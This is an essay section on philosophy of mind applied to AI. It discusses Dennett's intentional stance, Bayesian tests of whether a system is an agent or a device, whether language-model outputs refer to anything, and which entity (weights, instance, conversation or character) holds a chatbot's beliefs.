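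The Game of Life illustrates the same point with something more like a mind. It is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbours. In principle, someone could use a vast number of cells to build a computer that plays chess. An observer could use the rule to predict every cell perfectly. If she realises that the cells are playing chess, she can predict the computer's next move with far less work by looking for a good one, although she will sometimes be wrong because the program may play badly.

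This is a good answer to Nozick. The Martian already has all the data, and it is a mathematical fact that those data have a shorter description. But they may have more than one such description. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently. Both usually predict her behavior correctly, but they make different mistakes, for example about whether she will order steak or lobster, and each dismisses his own mistakes as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has found her real beliefs. In that case, he writes, "the choice of a pattern would indeed be up to the observer". So the existence of a pattern doesn't depend on observers, though which pattern they use may.

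### What about the observer's own beliefs?

Suppose a robot counts as looking for a cup only because Mira interprets it that way. Her interpretation is itself an intentional state. If every intentional state depends on someone's interpreting it, hers must depend on another person's interpretation, perhaps her brother's, and his on yet another person's. Mira and her brother can't avoid this by interpreting each other, because each would need to have thoughts before giving the other any. So not every intentional state can depend on an actual interpretation.

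Searle ends the regress with conscious minds, whose attitudes don't depend on anyone else's. But this doesn't explain how brains have such attitudes or why nothing else could.

Dennett's theory avoids the regress differently, because it requires only that the intentional stance *would* work on Mira, not that anyone has adopted it. One may still object that this explains minds by mentioning a possible interpreter, who would have a mind. The best response is to leave the interpreter out and say that Mira's behaviour is close to the best way of achieving some goal, given certain assumptions about her surroundings. Whether that is true doesn't depend on anybody's beliefs, just as the shortest route home doesn't.

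A similar regress threatens if we explain vision by saying that the brain produces a description of the scene, since something would have to read the description. Dennett suggested replacing the clever inner reader with stupider ones. A computer can multiply six by eight by adding six repeatedly, and it can add by manipulating binary digits, using parts that only switch between two states. Searle objects that even these parts handle 0s and 1s only for someone who reads them that way. He is right about the digits, but one switch can flip the next without anyone labelling either, so the lowest level doesn't need a reader. We would still have to explain why the robot's states are about cups, perhaps by how cups affect it.

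### Is it an agent or a device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a device by how it responds to its inputs and an agent by the goal it pursues. A falling stone is easier to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. The network that chose moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" is shorter than the huge list of numbers in its mechanical description.

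Here is a simplified version of their method. Something on a grid makes six moves, with four options each time, and every move takes it closer to the same one of 16 possible goals. Assume that only one option at each step leads towards that goal. A device that moves at random would produce this path with probability

(1/4)⁶ ≈ 0.00024

Now consider an agent that moves towards its goal with probability 0.9. We didn't know its goal in advance, so we divide by 16:

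0.9⁶/16 ≈ 0.033

The path is therefore about 136 times as probable if an agent made it. We multiply the starting odds by this ratio to get the new odds. A sceptic who began at 1 to 1,000 now has odds of 136 to 1,000, or a probability of about 12 percent.

| Probability that it is an agent | At first | After 6 moves | After 12 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 12% | 99.7% |
| Someone who began with even odds | 50% | 99% | over 99.99% |

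Orseau and colleagues' own experiments used four goals, even starting odds and a much wider range of devices, including ones that react to whatever is in front of them. When a triangle on the grid went straight to a balloon, the agent description did about 940 times better than the device description. When the triangle moved in circles, the device description did more than 100 million times better. When it moved at random, neither description did well, and the probability that it was a device was 92 percent.

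In the most revealing path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description of this path was better if agents could have only one goal throughout, but the agent description of the same movement was far better once the researchers allowed agents to change goals.

Observers can therefore differ in at least two ways, in their starting odds and in which explanations they consider. Differences in starting odds fade with evidence, as they did for the sceptic, unless someone began by treating one answer as impossible. Evidence may not remove differences in which explanations people consider. Suppose all the moves in the simplified example were in a straight line. A device that picks one of the four directions and keeps to it with probability 0.9 on each move would produce the path with probability 0.9⁶/4, four times the agent's figure. If the system goes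 straight on for another hundred moves without reaching its goal, the ratio will still be four to one.

An experimenter could settle the disagreement by putting a wall in the way, since something with a goal should go round it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) discusses the related idea that goal-directed systems should adapt well to unfamiliar conditions. So evidence can often resolve this kind of disagreement too, if someone thinks of the rival explanation and can intervene.

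A third kind of observer-relativity would remain even if we knew everything about a system's behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) consider a system whose response to every possible series of inputs is known. They prove that if the system is deterministic, there is always some combination of goal and beliefs for which its behaviour is the only best one. They do this by attributing to the system the belief that it will lose all hope of success if it ever acts differently. They suspect that this attribution is rarely, if ever, useful, but their proof means that no behaviour can show that a system is *not* an agent in their sense.

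More plausible attributions can also compete. Suppose a robot has to warn Mira of something at least once, and has left her a note. There is a 90 percent chance that she has read it and gone to the station; otherwise, she is still at home. The robot can't tell which, and it goes to her home. It may believe that she is probably at the station, where a second warning would be pointless, or it may be sure that she is at home. McGregor and colleagues show that an attribution of the second kind, which assumes that the system has failed so far, is always permissible if one of the first kind is. As *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also stresses, a given system can in general be interpreted as an agent in many ways.

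Simplicity rules out the silly attribution, because describing such beliefs takes as long as listing the behaviour, but it doesn't create a sharp boundary between agents and devices. If the devices include every possible program, some of them will work out the best way to reach a goal. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of such a program to the description. If that program were 20 bits long, the evidence could never favour the agent description by more than about a million to one (2²⁰), however long we watched. Evidence can therefore show that a system behaves like a planner, but not that it is an agent instead of a mechanism.

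Behaviour doesn't always settle the content of a belief either. Someone can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't distinguish these beliefs, because they are true in exactly the same situations. They suggest that differences in how a system processes information might distinguish them, since these differences affect its delays and errors. That would make it worthwhile to examine a system's internal workings, even for someone who began with Dennett's approach.

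### Do a language model's words refer to anything?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. Suppose such a model writes "A bat is stuck in the window". In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that this sentence isn't about a bat of any kind.

They imagine a woman called Sita who says the same sentence because she mistakes something in the window for the animal, though everyone else can see it is a piece of sports equipment. They think most people would judge that she has said something false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though the other meaning fitted the situation better. They then argue that all words need speakers' intentions to give them meaning, since any sound could have meant something else. For example, if Sita says there is something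 in the boot, her intention determines whether she is speaking British or Canadian English. They conclude that a model's outputs are meaningless because it has no such intentions, though people can still gain knowledge from those outputs.

The example of the bat is persuasive. It is less clear that a speaker needs a special intention to use a word with only one established meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss a case in which Sita repeats what someone else said about a bat without knowing which kind of bat that person meant. They accept that the earlier speaker's intention determines what she reported. They think such cases are rare among people, but a model might be in Sita's position most of the time.

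A schoolchild can refer to Napoleon because her use of the name goes back, through teachers and books, to people who met him. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think that language models can likewise refer by deferring to other speakers. Steffen Koch defends a more limited version, in which names and certain other terms inherit their reference from the model's training data.

However, a chain of earlier uses doesn't explain how a model settles on Paris, Texas, when that is the Paris under discussion. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) therefore adds a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, inferences, corrections and social uses that a speaker draws on according to the context. He thinks models may acquire a derivative form of such profiles from text. A profile can't replace the chain, though, just as a driver's expectations couldn't determine which of two matching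 barns she was seeing. If there were an exact copy of Paris on another planet, the profile would fit it equally well, and only the history of the name would connect the word with the city in France.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains what something represents by its function, and its function by a history of selection. A heart is for pumping because hearts that pumped were the ones passed on. Jumbly Grindrod has argued that a model's words can meet Millikan's conditions for meaning. Rhee describes a related proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that a model's internal states represent the world only if they carry information about it and were selected for doing so. But training selects states that help to predict text. A state that makes "Paris" more likely after "the capital of France is" might have the function of tracking the city, or only of tracking how people write.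 The first reading is more plausible if training also rewards a model for being right about the world.

These arguments differ in how much they demand of a model:

- Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, whom Hattiangadi and Schoubye also discuss, require interaction. They argue that models can't intend to refer to bats because they have had no independent causal contact with any.
- Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own argument doesn't require contact with bats, but it does involve anticipation. They say that Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect her audience to understand.
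- An inherited name needs neither, since someone can refer to Napoleon while expecting all the wrong things of him.
- On Millikan's approach, prediction matters because it determines which states training keeps, while the contact with the world can be other people's.
- Rhee's profiles depend on dealings with other speakers, such as accepting corrections and returning to an earlier topic.

Perhaps people merely read meaning into what a model writes. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, discuss this worry with reference to ELIZA, an early chatbot that users credited with understanding because of superficial cues. Cappelen and Dever observe that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but persists with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that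 better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

An artificial system's intentional states may be an illusion, but an illusion shouldn't help us predict anything. Someone who thinks ELIZA knows French history will be wrong about its next answer, whereas someone who thinks a current model does will usually be right. By Dennett's standard, the pattern in the model's answers is real. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept this and still deny that the model *intends* anything. They disagree with Dennett about whether having an intention takes more than fitting such a pattern.

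### Which thing would have the belief?

David Chalmers asked in a 2025 paper what we are talking to when we talk to a language model. There are at least four candidates. The first is the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. The second is an instance, which is a copy of the weights running on a particular machine. The third is the conversation, with its record of what each side has written, and the fourth is the character the model is playing, such as a helpful assistant.

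Suppose Mira tells a chatbot that her cup is broken, and it takes this into account for the rest of the conversation. The belief that her cup is broken can't belong to the weights, which haven't changed and are also being used in conversations with many people who have never heard of the cup. It doesn't fit an instance well either, because a different machine might handle her next message using the record of the conversation. The conversation seems the best candidate. But the belief that Paris is the capital of France shows up in almost every conversation, and that is a reason to attribute it to the weights. If Mira asks the chatbot to play a detective who suspects the butler, the suspicion belongs to the character and ends when the game does.

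For Dennett, the bearer of a belief would presumably be whatever we can best predict by attributing the belief to it, so different beliefs could have different bearers. This resembles the selection claim, except that the observer is now picking out a mind instead of a cup. Someone who has only had one conversation with a model is like the agent that could only push the saucer, since she never needs to distinguish the conversation from the weights. But anyone who thinks a model has *intrinsic* intentional states has to say which of these things has them, regardless of what observers find useful.

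A general theory of when two AI systems are the same may not help her. Ferrario (2025) proposes in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that two systems of the same kind are identical if they have the same technical function and meet the same criteria of trustworthiness to a compatible degree. A system can therefore remain the same system after retraining, which is useful for a regulator checking whether a hospital still uses the approved system. But two copies of a chatbot could count as identical under this theory even if only one has any record of Mira's cup.

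### Beliefs without experience

Even if we knew which thing had the beliefs, we might not know whether it was conscious. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes an early passage in which Dennett says that some computers undeniably are intentional systems, "whether or not any computer can be conscious". We can predict a chess program's moves by saying that it wants to protect its queen, but that gives us no reason to think that losing the queen feels like anything to it. Freire and colleagues similarly distinguish agency, such as planning and communicating, from experience, such as pain and pleasure, and point out that attributing agency to a system doesn't automatically imply that it has experiences or a welfare of its own.

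Someone who agrees with Searle might reply that *real* intentional states are closely connected with consciousness, so finding them in a machine would tell us a great deal about whether it is conscious. But predicting the machine's behaviour wouldn't establish that it has real intentional states. To establish that, we would already have to know a good deal about whether it was conscious. Intentional states are easy to detect only if predicting behaviour is enough to establish them, and in that sense they are poor evidence of consciousness.

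Moral responsibility is a separate matter. Keshet argues that it requires an agent who can make commitments and regard its actions as its own. He denies that language models can do this, partly because they produce each word by sampling from a set of probabilities, and randomness isn't choice. He is right that randomness doesn't make anyone responsible. But he also infers that a model lacks commitments because we can fully describe it by how probable each output is given its inputs. This is less convincing, since a description of that form might exist for a person too. Something can also matter morally without being responsible for what it does. It is wrong to kick a dog, for example, even though a dog can't make promises.
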